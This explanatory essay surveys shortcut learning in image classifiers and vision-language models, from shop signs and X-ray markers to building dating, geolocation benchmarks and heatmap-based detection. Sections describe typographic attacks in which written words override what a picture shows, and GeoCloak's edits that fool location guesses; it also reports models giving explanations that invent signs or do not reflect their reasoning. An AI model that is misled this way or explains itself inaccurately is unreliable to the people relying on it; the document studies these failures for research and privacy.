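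Palepu and Beam then trained the network further on about 2,200 unmarked X-rays, but its AUC with misleading symbols was still only 0.012. They also trained a CLIP-style network on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. Misleading symbols reduced its AUC to 0.165, but the same further training raised it to 0.648. The reports did not prevent the shortcut, though they seem to have made it easier to unlearn. The researchers acknowledge that the symbols predicted the conditions more reliably than marks on real X-rays usually do.

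### What a shop sign teaches a network

Signs are legitimate evidence if the task is to identify the type of shop. Movshovitz-Attias, Yu and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 1.2 million pictures of shopfronts in 208 categories, without transcriptions of the signs (*Ontological Supervision for Fine Grained Classification of Street View Storefronts*). They took the training and test pictures from separate areas so that no shop could appear in both sets. The network's first answer was right for 69% of the test pictures.

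To test whether the network used the signs, the researchers blurred the most informative words in five photographs. With the word "Dental" blurred, the network classified a dental centre as a beauty salon. It still recognised a car dealership without the word "Auto", and it still classified a McDonald's without its name as a fast food restaurant, with a probability of 86%. For an artificial picture that contained only the word "Pharmacy", it gave the category "pharmacy" a probability of 97%. The network had evidently learned what some words look like and which shops they belong to, but six pictures are too few to show how often it relied on them.

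The researchers' labelling method made the network likely to learn to use signs. A program transcribed the writing in each picture and searched within about a block for a known business whose name, telephone number or other details matched. A picture entered the collection only if enough of its text matched, so shops without legible signs were probably rare in the training data. A collection of city photographs labelled by reading street signs would have the same bias.

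Writing can also mislead a network that is supposed to use it. Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues mention billboards, passing buses and a petrol station where the only legible sign belonged to the Burger King behind it. Sharifi Noorian, Psyllidis and Bozzon (2019), in *ST-Sem*, address part of this problem by handling writing separately. One network classifies the shopfront by its appearance, while other programs find the words, transcribe them, identify the language and compare their meaning with the names of the shop types. The final score is a weighted average:

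*S* = *w* · *S*(appearance) + (1 − *w*) · *S*(text)

The weight *w* is the accuracy of the appearance score divided by the sum of the two accuracies. On three sets of pictures, including one of 1,100 shopfronts in the United States and Germany, the researchers report an 80% improvement over methods that use only appearance.

Setting *w* to 1 makes an architecture classifier ignore the text score, but it can still use the signs in a photograph. The appearance network receives the whole picture and can learn the colours or strokes of the writing.

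### Models that read the words

Training encourages vision-language models, unlike ordinary classifiers, to read. CLIP learns to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. Captions on the web often repeat words that appear in the picture, so recognising those words helps with the matching. The drawback is that a written word can override what the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, credits Goh and colleagues with first describing this effect. Researchers call its deliberate use a typographic attack.

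In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how much written words mislead image models. They took 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside a note that says "taxi". They also made one version of each photograph with the writing painted over and another with the word added back digitally. The models had to choose between the object and the word. The handwritten notes reduced accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type vision-language models. One version of CLIP fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the word over the object.

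Scores varied more widely among models that answer questions in text. The LLaVA models all use that version of CLIP to process pictures, but one of the smallest scored 39.5% with the notes, while the largest, which has a much bigger language model, scored 84.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 91.1% and GPT-4o 96.8%, and both scored more than 99% on the pictures without writing. Larger models did not always do better, as the middle one of three Gemma 3 models did worse than the smallest.

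Most street signs are printed, so it matters whether printed words have the same effect on models as handwritten ones. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that the effects are very similar. But in their results for CLIP-type models that were at least 90% accurate without the writing, printed words misled the models in about 43% of the pictures and handwritten words in 31%. Handwriting was slightly more effective than print at misleading models that answer in text.

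Scores on the handwritten notes also depended on the training collection, ranging from 68% to 92% for one network design trained on different sets of web pictures. The design scored 89% after training on one large pool, but 71% after training on pictures that CLIP had selected from that pool. CLIP may tend to select pictures in which the caption appears as writing, which would train the next model even more to read text. The experiment did not test this explanation.

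*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) still describes irrelevant text as a serious weakness of CLIP. Its method finds the parts of the network that respond to text and alters them directly, and it reports substantial improvements without further training. *Not What You Asked For* describes SceneTAP, a system in which a language model plans misleading text that fits naturally into a scene. Such text is closer to what appears in ordinary street photographs than a sticky note is.

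### A Japanese restaurant in Paris

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of script on a classifier of cities or architecture. The Delft comparison of Pittsburgh and Tokyo comes close, since one network often highlighted Japanese signs, but nobody removed the signs to see whether its predictions changed. A hypothetical set of photographs can at least illustrate what to expect.

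Suppose a collection has 2,000 photographs each of Tokyo and Paris. Japanese writing is visible in 70% of the Tokyo pictures and 1% of the Paris ones. The façades indicate the right city 85% of the time, with or without writing. A classifier that combines both cues as well as possible would get these results:

| Group | Photographs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, with Japanese writing | 1,400 | 1,400 |
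| Tokyo, without | 600 | 510 |
| Paris, without | 1,980 | 1,683 |
| Paris, with Japanese writing | 20 | 0 |
| All | 4,000 | 3,593 |

A classifier that distinguishes photographs of Paris from photographs of Tokyo is 90% accurate, but it labels every Japanese restaurant in Paris as Tokyo. Japanese writing is 70 times as common in the Tokyo photographs as in the Paris ones, while a façade that looks Parisian is only 5.7 times as common in the Paris photographs as in the Tokyo ones. When a photograph contains both, the odds are therefore about 12 to 1 in favour of Tokyo (a probability of 92.5%), however typical the building is of Paris.

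The same classifier does better when someone blanks the signs in a photograph of a Tokyo street. The absence of Japanese writing favours Paris by 3.3 to 1, but a façade typical of Tokyo favours Tokyo by 5.7 to 1. The probability of Tokyo drops from 99.7% to 63%, so the classifier still gives the right answer. Japanese writing is strong evidence for Tokyo, but its absence is only weak evidence for Paris.

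A network that had learned nothing about façades would label a photograph "Tokyo" if it detected Japanese writing and "Paris" otherwise, and would be right for 84.5% of the collection. A network that used only façades would be right for 85%, so a same-source test could hardly distinguish the two. Blanking the signs would distinguish them, because the script-only network would get every blanked Tokyo street wrong, while the façade-only network would still be right 85% of the time. The restaurant could not show whether a network had learned about façades, because even the classifier that uses both cues well gets it wrong.

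A model that can read words, such as CLIP, might place a restaurant in Paris in Tokyo if the name "Tokyo" appears above the door. A network that relies only on the type of script would not get that cue, because the name is in Latin letters. The SCAM results make this kind of mistake plausible, although they concern objects photographed with sticky notes rather than cities.

The network may never have been trained on images with flat patches over signs, so the patch itself could affect its prediction. The experimenter should therefore put patches of the same size on bare walls for comparison. Blanking only the characters leaves the signboards visible. Many in Tokyo hang vertically from the edge of a building, and their shape and number could still identify the city.

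## What vision-language models use to judge a city photograph

General-purpose vision-language models such as GPT and Gemini learn from pictures and text from all over the web, so their photographs of Tokyo don't all come from one archive, as they might for a classifier trained on two cities. A week of rain or one photographer's watermark is therefore a poor clue to the city in most of their training data. But web pictures are also biased, because people photograph and write about some places far more than others.

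### The Paris of the web

Impett and Offert (2023), in *There Is a Digital Art History*, looked for this bias in CLIP. They took up Doersch and colleagues' question of what makes Paris look like Paris, and collected 10,000 Street View pictures of the city at regular intervals of latitude and longitude. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched the sentence "A photo of Paris" and mapped the scores by colour.

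All the pictures show Paris, but the scores were highest in the centre, especially at landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and much lower towards the outskirts. The pictures that best matched Los Angeles came from the outskirts. Impett and Offert conclude that for CLIP, Paris consists of landmarks and Haussmann's boulevards. The captioned web pictures in CLIP's training data probably favour landmarks, as do the Flickr photographs that Doersch and colleagues avoided.

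Every picture came from Street View, which largely rules out differences between sources as an explanation. But the centre and the outskirts also differ in their trees, shops and traffic, and the experiment did not separate these from the buildings. The researchers present the result as a map and give no numbers.

### Dating famous buildings

Szu-Tu and colleagues measured the effect of fame with YearGuessr, their benchmark for dating buildings. A model receives a photograph of a façade, sometimes with its coordinates, and has to say when the building was built. They started from 90,230 Wikimedia Commons pages on buildings and structures, took the first picture from each and removed duplicates. They then used CLIP to discard 26,338 pictures that did not look enough like a façade. The remaining buildings date from 1001 to 2024, and 63% of them are in the Americas. The test set contains 11,087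 buildings, none of which appear in the training set.

One measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which a model misses. Another is interval accuracy, the share of buildings that a model dates to within a set number of years:

IA₅ = (number of buildings with |predicted year − true year| ≤ 5) / (number of buildings)

Szu-Tu and colleagues measured each building's fame by counting views of its Wikipedia page between July 2023 and July 2024, then divided the buildings into five bins by number of views. The table gives IA₅ for the least and most viewed bins. Only the first six models answer in text.

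| Model | Under 100 views | Over 100,000 views | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 58.4% | +34.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0% | 48.7% | +29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 16.9% | 34.2% | +17.4 |
| Grok 2 | 25.8% | 42.5% | +16.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26.8% | 43.4% | +16.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5% | 32.7% | +14.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional network) | 16.6% | 12.7% | −3.9 |
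| CLIP, without further training | 13.5% | 8.0% | −5.6 |
| Swin-B (vision transformer) | 15.9% | 9.1% | −6.8 |
| YearCLIP (the researchers' own model) | 20.2% | 12.4% | −7.8 |

Of the 23 models in the main results, all 15 that answer in text did better on the most viewed buildings, and the other eight did worse. The published percentages are consistent with a most viewed group of only 113 buildings, which gives the 58.4% a margin of error of about nine points either way. Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain is much too large to be chance. ConvNeXt-B's loss amounts to four or five buildings and could be chance, although the other seven models that don't answer in text also did worse.

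### Recalling a date or reading a façade

Szu-Tu and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the models memorised the dates of famous buildings during training and recall them instead of working them out from the architecture. The other models' lower accuracy on famous buildings supports this. If these buildings were easier to date by eye, a network trained on façades should also do better on them. The researchers suggest that famous buildings are harder to date because many mix styles or have been renovated.

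A rough calculation shows how much recall would explain the gains. If Gemini 2.0 Flash recalls the correct date for a share *r* of the famous buildings and dates the rest as well as it dates obscure ones, then 0.584 = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.242, so *r* is about 45%. The same calculation gives 37% for GPT-4o mini and 18% for Claude 3 Haiku.

Memorisation could mean that a model was trained on the same photograph, which is quite possible for pictures from Wikipedia, or that it recognises the building in an unfamiliar photograph and recalls its date from text. CLIP's result makes the second more likely, because CLIP was also trained on captioned web pictures yet did worse on famous buildings. Captions seldom give a building's construction date, while encyclopaedia articles usually do, so the advantage may come from the large language model in the other systems. Asking the models to name each building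 would test this.

The comparison does not match buildings by age or region, so the bins may differ in more than fame. Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates were off by an average of 24 years in the Americas and 58 years in Europe. If famous buildings are more often European, that alone makes them harder to date, and recall must account for even more of the gain. The same regional difference could explain why networks trained mainly on American buildings did worse on famous ones.

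The models seem to use architecture as well as recall. On obscure buildings, where recall is unlikely, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more accurate than ConvNeXt-B, which had trained on 33,337 pictures from the same collection. Gemini 1.5 Pro's date estimates were off by an average of 21 years for unrenovated buildings and 35 years for renovated ones. A new façade would not affect a recalled date, so the model seems to have used the building's appearance in many cases. However, renovated buildings are probably older on average, and the models made much larger errors on old buildings.

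Whether this recall is a fault depends on the purpose, as with palm trees and street signs. It helps someone who wants to know the age of a cathedral, but the score on cathedrals is misleading for someone who wants to date ordinary houses.

A landmark's fame also seems to help models identify where a photograph was taken. In *GeoCloak*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right city for 73.0% of photographs dominated by a world-famous landmark and 48.3% of other photographs. But the model had also judged which landmarks were world-famous, so it could have put photographs of landmarks it failed to recognise in the second group. *GeoContext* (2026) cites another 2026 study, HoloGeo, which reports that models give too much weight to visually prominent landmarks.

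### The clues that models mention

Most street photographs contain no famous landmark, so a model needs other clues to locate them. Researchers have mostly relied on the text the models generate to find out which clues they use.

*Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 300 Street View panoramas from large cities. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of them within one kilometre of the right spot and 82% within 25 kilometres. A second language model sorted the clues in Gemini's written reasoning into the 16 types mentioned earlier. Building style appeared in the reasoning for 97% of the pictures, and vehicles appeared least often. The average error was smallest for pictures where the reasoning included a station, airport or bus stop, and next smallest where it included language or text.

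These counts do not show that building style matters most. By the entropy formula given earlier, a clue that appears in 97% of cases carries at most 0.19 bits of information about anything, including whether the answer is right. The small errors for stations are also hard to interpret, because stations are often in busy centres with many signs and well-known buildings nearby.

The researchers also noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 141 kilometres, although it located almost half the pictures to within one kilometre. They suspect that the model looks for "decisive evidence" and guesses wildly when it finds none. This explanation is plausible, but the average is weak support for it, because a single picture placed 14,000 kilometres away adds 47 kilometres to the average over 300 pictures.

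Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, used statistics to connect clues with success. They tested ten models, including o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 6,152 street pictures from 396 cities. Each model had to report whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, whether it was urban, and whether it contained a landmark. The researchers then fitted two regressions:

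ln(odds of naming the right city) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

ln(distance error) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the model reported a feature and 0 if it did not, and the weights and the constant *b* are fitted separately in each regression. A weight of 0.69 in the first regression means that the odds of a correct answer are twice as high when the model reports the feature, and a weight of −0.69 in the second means that the error is half as large. Nearly all the models answered correctly more often with urban, outdoor and street-level scenes and with landmarks. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception for landmarks because it reported one in 99.67% of the pictures, compared with 41.77% for the other models, so its landmark reports were no help in telling easy pictures from hard ones.

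The main weakness is that the features are the models' own reports. A model that recognises a particular church will probably report a landmark, while one that doesn't may report only a building. A model can therefore report a landmark because it has recognised the place, rather than recognise the place because of the landmark. The researchers had also removed by hand any pictures without signs or other clear clues, so signs were more common in the test than on an average street.

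### Lagos, São Paulo and other likely guesses

Accuracy also varies with the wealth and size of a city. In *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, LLaMA 3.2 11B and LLaVA 1.6 13B on 1,200 Street View pictures. Half the pictures came from 60 of the world's most populous cities, at most two per country. The researchers classed 20 of these cities as developed, because they are among the 50 cities with the most millionaires, and the other 40 as developing.

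On average, the four models named the right city for 48.8% of the pictures from developed cities and 41.7% of those from developing ones. The gap was 12.5 points for LLaVA (the figure quoted in the abstract), 8.5 for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Average accuracy differed more by population, at 52.4% for cities of more than ten million people and 38.5% for smaller ones. The two gaps may overlap, because a ranking by number of millionaires favours large cities.

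The other half of the pictures came from ten cities in each of six countries. For these, the models often named the country's largest or best-known city. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 43.7% of the Nigerian pictures, although only 10% came from there, and it never answered "Nnewi" or "Uyo". Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" for 60.3% of the Brazilian pictures. The models could make these errors without a misleading cue in the picture. If a model can identify Nigeria but not the city, and most of the Nigerian pictures in its training data show Lagos, then Lagos is its best guess. That guess is usually wrong in this test because the test includes equal numbers of pictures from all ten cities.

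Huang and colleagues also argue that the models associate modern streets with rich countries and undeveloped surroundings with poor ones. GPT-4o placed city scenes from Cape Town in San Diego and Nice, and LLaMA mistook high-rises in Krasnoyarsk for New York. These are individual examples, and not all of their examples fit this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro mistook a more rural picture of Madrid for Seville, which is also in Spain.

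A test with Chinatowns gives better evidence about whether Chinese writing and red lanterns mislead the models. It used ten pictures from each of six Chinatowns, in Bangkok, Johannesburg, Lima, London, New York and Sydney. GPT-4o named the right city in 88% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 84%, so these cues did not usually lead them to answer with a city in China. Unlike the hypothetical classifier that mistook Japanese restaurants in Paris for Tokyo, which had only two cues, these models can also use traffic signs and other languages. But all six Chinatowns are well established, and the models may have learned what each one looks like, so the result does not show how they would handle a single Chinese restaurant in a small town.

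Huang and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the Street View pictures, by testing them on pictures of the same 30 places in Denver, Las Vegas and New York from different years. The models named the right city for 79.2% of the 2014 pictures, 84.6% of the 2019 pictures and 82.5% of the 2024 pictures. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before the 2024 pictures, so they could not have memorised those pictures, but they may still have learned what the places look like from older ones.

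### Reasons given after the answer

A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. It can mention a clue that had no influence and leave out one that did. The prompt also affects which clues appear. Huang and colleagues told the models to consider eleven features, including buildings, language and shops. The list did not include lens blur or file compression, which some image encoders can detect.

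In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly identified a street in Kano, Nigeria. Its explanation mentioned tropical vegetation, architecture that might be African, and the lack of legible signs or number plates. That description would fit hundreds of cities, so it cannot explain why the model chose Kano.

*GeoRC* (2026) compares the explanations of vision-language models with those of human experts. The experts considered several places and ruled them out one by one, whereas the models whose explanations scored poorly named a place immediately and then justified it. Even the best closed models described road signs not in the picture, or identified a building as an industrial complex in another country. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports cases where earlier geolocation systems gave the correct location but faulty reasoning.

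Both papers judge explanations against human ones. *Where on Earth?* (2025) measures how closely a model's reasoning correlates with its answer, using clues that people marked. Such comparisons can expose invented signs, but an explanation can match an expert's without describing what the model used.

### Changing the clues in the picture

Editing a clue in the photograph and asking the model again avoids this problem, because the evidence is the change in the model's answer, not its explanation. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) does this for writing in the scene. It compares the original photograph with one version that has selected words removed and three that have them replaced. The replacements either fit the real location, have no connection with it, or point to a different place. One example is a street in Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands while everything else suggests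 North America. *GeoContext* reports that false place names moved the predictions by hundreds of kilometres.

Wu and colleagues edited objects and background buildings as well as writing. They wanted to protect people's privacy by making photographs harder to locate, but their results also give some evidence about which clues matter. Their program works in rounds:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the clues to the location, marks where they are, scores how precisely each one identifies the place and makes a guess.
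2. The program chooses a clue with a high score and a small area. It can erase or replace an object, replace text, add a false clue, or change the style of background buildings and plants. It can also add noise designed to disrupt image models.
3. It rejects the edit if the main objects have changed or if the picture has become too different from the original, as measured by CLIP.
4. It stops when Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer names the right country, or after 20 rounds.

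The researchers left out photographs dominated by world-famous landmarks, then tested several models, including three from 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Plus), on the rest.

| Model | Right city, original photographs | Right city, edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.3% | 9.5% |
| o3 | 46.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 31.1% | 6.5% |

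The noise explains only a small part of the drop. On one of the four sets of photographs, editing only the clues cut average accuracy from 24.1% to 5.1%, while adding only noise cut it to 15.4%. Recent models therefore depend heavily on details that can change without altering the main subject of a photograph.

Wu and colleagues conclude from the edits that identifying the city often depends on one specific clue, while clues to the country are spread across the scene and include architecture. When the edits hid only the city, the last successful edit was most often erasing a small object, such as a street sign or house number (37.3% of cases). When they also hid the country, the last successful edit was erasure in only 16.9% of cases and text replacement in 36.5%. Hiding the city took a median of two rounds, and hiding the country took five. In one case, two attempts to change a shop sign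 altered the picture too much. The program then replaced a Moroccan-style sofa, and the prediction changed from Morocco to Algeria.

The experiment does not isolate any single cue. Many of the edits added false information as well as removing true information, so a lower score does not show how much the model relied on the original cue. The program also kept editing until Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer, which made a large drop in that model's score almost certain. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are more informative because neither was used in the editing. Equally large edits to irrelevant parts of the pictures would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

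Warning the models about false clues helped only a little. When the researchers told the five models to look for manipulated or conflicting clues and ignore them, average accuracy rose from 11.1% to 15.9% on the edited photographs and fell from 43.4% to 41.6% on the originals. Either the models could not find the false clues, or too little genuine evidence remained.

Adding a clue can have a much larger effect than removing one. A different paper with the same short title, *GeoCloak* (2026), describes a photograph that a model placed in Columbus, Ohio. Removing the main clue didn't change the answer, but adding a plaque for the Cuban writer José Martí changed it to Coral Gables, Florida. Japanese writing in the hypothetical Tokyo photographs showed the same asymmetry. A model may have used a clue even if removing it doesn't change the answer, because the remaining clues can be enough to support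 that answer.

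## How a shortcut is detected

The builder of a city classifier can examine it much more closely than an outsider can examine Gemini, because the builder has the training photographs, can train more models on parts of them, and can look inside the network. It makes sense to start with tests that need only photographs and labels, because they show which cues are worth the work of editing pictures or searching the network's internal units.

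*Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) applies most of these tests to a single task. It examines nine models that compare pictures from before and after a disaster and judge how badly each building is damaged. The models are supposed to judge the building itself, but damage tends to cluster, so the state of the neighbouring buildings also helps to predict the label. The test pictures come from the public xBD collection and show 53,850 buildings with four levels of damage. Although satellites photograph roofs rather than façades, a city classifier can go wrong in the same way, by judging the surroundings instead of the building.

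### Training on the cue alone

The simplest test is to train a new model only on the suspected cue. The builder could use a rectangle cut from the top of each photograph to test the sky, or a crop of each sign to test signs. To test colour and light, the builder can shrink the whole picture to 8 by 8 pixels, which removes every window. If the new model does clearly better than chance on held-out photographs, the cue predicts the label. In the collection of a thousand photographs, a model trained only on the sky should reach about 90% accuracy.

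The crops can contain other cues. If the builder keeps every sky pixel and blacks out the rest, the edge of the black area is the skyline, and the model can learn the shapes of roofs. A rectangle entirely within the sky avoids this. If Tokyo photographs contain more signs than Paris photographs, the number of sign crops per photograph would indicate the city, so the model should get one crop at a time.

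If a simple classifier can accurately read a cue from a network's internal features, the cue is available to the network, but the network may not use it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to recognise blond hair in pictures of celebrities. In one training set of 10,000 pictures, all but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. The other set was roughly balanced. A simple classifier could read gender from the internal features of both networks almost equally well, with an AUC of 0.98 for the unbalanced set and 0.97 for the balanced one. Yet only the network trained on the unbalanced set relied heavily on gender, and it did much worse than the other on its worst group.

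Conversely, the builder can remove everything except the intended subject. Guo and colleagues trained one model on crops that showed a building with a four-pixel rim, and another on crops that included the surroundings. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each damage level and averages the levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Macro-F1 was 0.785 with the surroundings and 0.744 without them. Most of the information needed was therefore in the building, but this comparison does not show which information a model uses when it is given both the building and its surroundings.

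Removing a building's surroundings from the image lowered macro-F1 by 0.09 points for floods, compared with 0.01 for other disasters. The official damage scale partly defines flood damage by the water around a building, so the surroundings are part of what a model should learn about flood damage. The researchers therefore left floods out of their later tests for shortcuts.

### Accuracy by group

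The next step is to calculate accuracy for each group. This showed that the cloud rule, which was 90% accurate overall, was always wrong in two of the four groups. The test requires someone to record the cue for each test photograph. It works with any property, including a building's popularity, and grouping by popularity showed that models were probably recalling the construction dates of famous buildings.

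The groups that can reveal a shortcut are usually small. If the builder holds back 200 of the thousand photographs, only ten show city A under a clear sky. A model that gets six of these right could have a true accuracy between about 26% and 88%. With 100 photographs in the group, the margin shrinks to about ten points either way, so it is worth collecting more such photographs for the test. The lowest group score is also misleading when there are many small groups. A model with a true accuracy of 85% in each of 20 groups of ten photographs has a 64% chance of scoring 60% or less in at least one group.

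Guo and colleagues grouped buildings by whether their damage level matched that of their neighbours within about 30 metres. They called a damaged building isolated if fewer than a quarter of its neighbours were damaged, and an intact one isolated if at least three-quarters were. These two groups contained only 704 and 544 buildings. When most neighbours had the same damage level as the building, the nine models gave the right level 94% to 96% of the time. But they detected only 50% to 68% of the isolated damaged buildings and correctly classified only 57% to 78% of the isolated intact ones. The overall scores did not reveal this, since the models' macro-F1 ranged only from 0.786 to 0.822. The model with the highest macro-F1 ranked fifth when the researchers averaged the results for the two isolated groups.

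A low score in one group can also mean that its pictures are harder. The model that saw only the building could not use neighbouring damage as a clue, but it still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in damaged neighbourhoods. Isolated damage is rare in the training data and may look different because there is less debris around it. In city photographs, the few clear pictures of city A might all show one unusual suburb, and a model that saw only façades would then do badly on them too.

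### Photographs from a new source

Testing on photographs from a new source can reveal a cue that grouping misses because nobody recorded it, such as the camera. This works only if the cue is not linked to the label in the new photographs. For the two cities, the builder would need pictures taken by other people on many different days, with the same mix of cameras in both cities.

Guo and colleagues ran such a test on the Turkish town of İslahiye after the February 2023 earthquakes. None of the models had trained on the town. Three models had macro-F1 scores of 0.35 to 0.48, compared with 0.81 to 0.82 on xBD, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the İslahiye labels have three damage levels instead of four. One model recognised only one of the 72 destroyed buildings. A building's neighbours are a worse guide to its damage in İslahiye, where 43% of damaged buildings stood among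 intact ones, compared with 10% in xBD's non-flood disasters.

A shortcut is only one possible cause of a drop in accuracy. The new images also differed in light, building types and weather. On the snowy outskirts, one model labelled 11 of 38 intact buildings as damaged, probably because snow had changed the ground around them between the two images. Training a model on some of the new images and testing it on the rest would show whether the task itself is harder on these images.

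Passing a new-source test does not rule out a shortcut either. Japanese writing and the plane trees along a boulevard will still predict the city in any new set of ordinary street photographs, so whoever builds the test has to deliberately include Tokyo streets without signs and Japanese restaurants in Paris.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

If these tests point to a problem, a heatmap can help to locate it. Grad-CAM, the method used in the Delft experiment on Pittsburgh and Tokyo, comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016). It works in five steps:

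1. Run the photograph through the network and record the output of the last convolutional layer. For each feature *k*, this is a grid *A*ₖ, often 14 by 14 cells, that gives the strength of the feature in each part of the picture.
2. Choose a city and take its score *s* before softmax. For every feature and cell, calculate the gradient ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*), which is how much the score would change if the feature became slightly stronger in that cell.
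3. Average the gradients over all *Z* cells to get one weight per feature: *α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).
4. Add up the weighted grids and replace negative values with zero: *L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and display it in colour.

Suppose a cloud feature has weight 0.5 and strength 4 in a cell of sky, and a window feature has weight 0.2 and strength 3 in a cell of façade. The heatmap value is then 2.0 in the sky cell and 0.6 in the façade cell. If a feature for tiled roofs has weight −0.3 and strength 5 in a third cell, its contribution is −1.5, which the map shows as zero.

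Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because regions with those values probably belong to other classes, and without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. In a classifier with two cities, however, evidence against one city is evidence for the other, so the builder should make a map for each. Even then, the maps cannot mark something that is missing from the picture. For example, a network may label a street "Paris" because it detects no Japanese writing.

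Averaging the gradients in step 3 can also put heat in the wrong place. In a grid with two cells, one of cloudy sky and one of concrete wall, a feature for smooth grey surfaces might have strength 2 in both. If the later layers use this feature only in the sky, the gradient might be 1 there and 0 on the wall. The average is 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 0.5 × 2 = 1. HiResCAM, a later method, multiplies each gradient by the feature's strength in the same cell before adding up the features, which gives 2 for the sky and 0 for the wall.

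*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM marks the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. It also finds that Grad-CAM's maps are often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. The two methods agree for ResNet-18 because it averages over the grid, which gives every cell the same gradient. VGG11 and the shallow networks in the Delft experiment do not average this way, so their heatmaps could have marked the wrong regions.

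### When heatmaps mislead

The best way to check a heatmap method is to plant a cue and see whether the heatmap highlights it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that had learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the picture. On pictures with the square, the hottest point fell in that corner 100% of the time for Grad-CAM and 96% of the time for a plain saliency map, which shows how the score responds to each pixel. On pictures without the square, it still fell there 92% and 56% of the time, respectively. A developer who saw Grad-CAM highlight the same empty corner in picture after picture would have good reason to be suspicious. Shortcuts based on clouds or shop signs would be harder to notice, because these appear in different places from picture to picture.

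In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted three cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The heatmaps could reveal the tag and the stripes if the examiner already suspected the cue and chose pictures that contained it. They were much less reliable for the blur. Haze, colour casts and file compression could cause similar trouble in city photographs, because they affect the whole picture. The heatmaps also gave false alarms, indicating that a network relied on the planted cue when it did not.

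The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heatmaps or other explanations, while a control group saw only the classifier's predictions. None of the explanations helped people detect the problem if they had not been told what to look for. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests the network's response to a named concept helped, and only when the cue was visible.

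The study used four gradient-based heatmap methods but not Grad-CAM, so its results may not fully apply to Grad-CAM. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) scores explanations differently and argues that some can help detect unknown cues.

Some saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a tool for editing chest X-rays, cites studies in which the maps stayed nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Such maps mostly trace edges in the picture. The builder can repeat this check in a few minutes. If a random network produces similar heatmaps, the heatmaps are weak evidence of what the trained network has learned.

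Even a consistent heatmap can be hard to interpret. *Explainability of Deep Learning Models for Urban Space Perception* (Sangers, van Gemert and van Cranenburgh, 2022) applied Grad-CAM to networks that predict how people judge a street. Grad-CAM highlighted the sky in 49 of the 50 street views that a vision transformer rated wealthiest and in 21 of the 50 it rated poorest. For a convolutional network trained on the same pictures, Grad-CAM highlighted mostly grass, roads and trees in the wealthiest streets, and never the sky.

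The transformer may have responded to good weather, or to the open sky above streets with low houses and large gardens, which could be a valid sign of wealth. The heatmaps do not distinguish these explanations. It is also unclear whether the two networks used different cues or whether Grad-CAM works differently on them. One person annotated all the maps. Sangers and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that a network can be altered to produce any desired Grad-CAM map without losing accuracy.

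Guo and colleagues give a rough idea of how imprecise a heat map can be. For one isolated destroyed building, a model given an image that included the surroundings wrongly classified the building as intact, with only 1% of the heat on the building. The model given only the building classified it as destroyed, with 83% of the heat there. The remaining 17% must have fallen on the four-pixel rim or on the blacked-out area, which contained no visual information.

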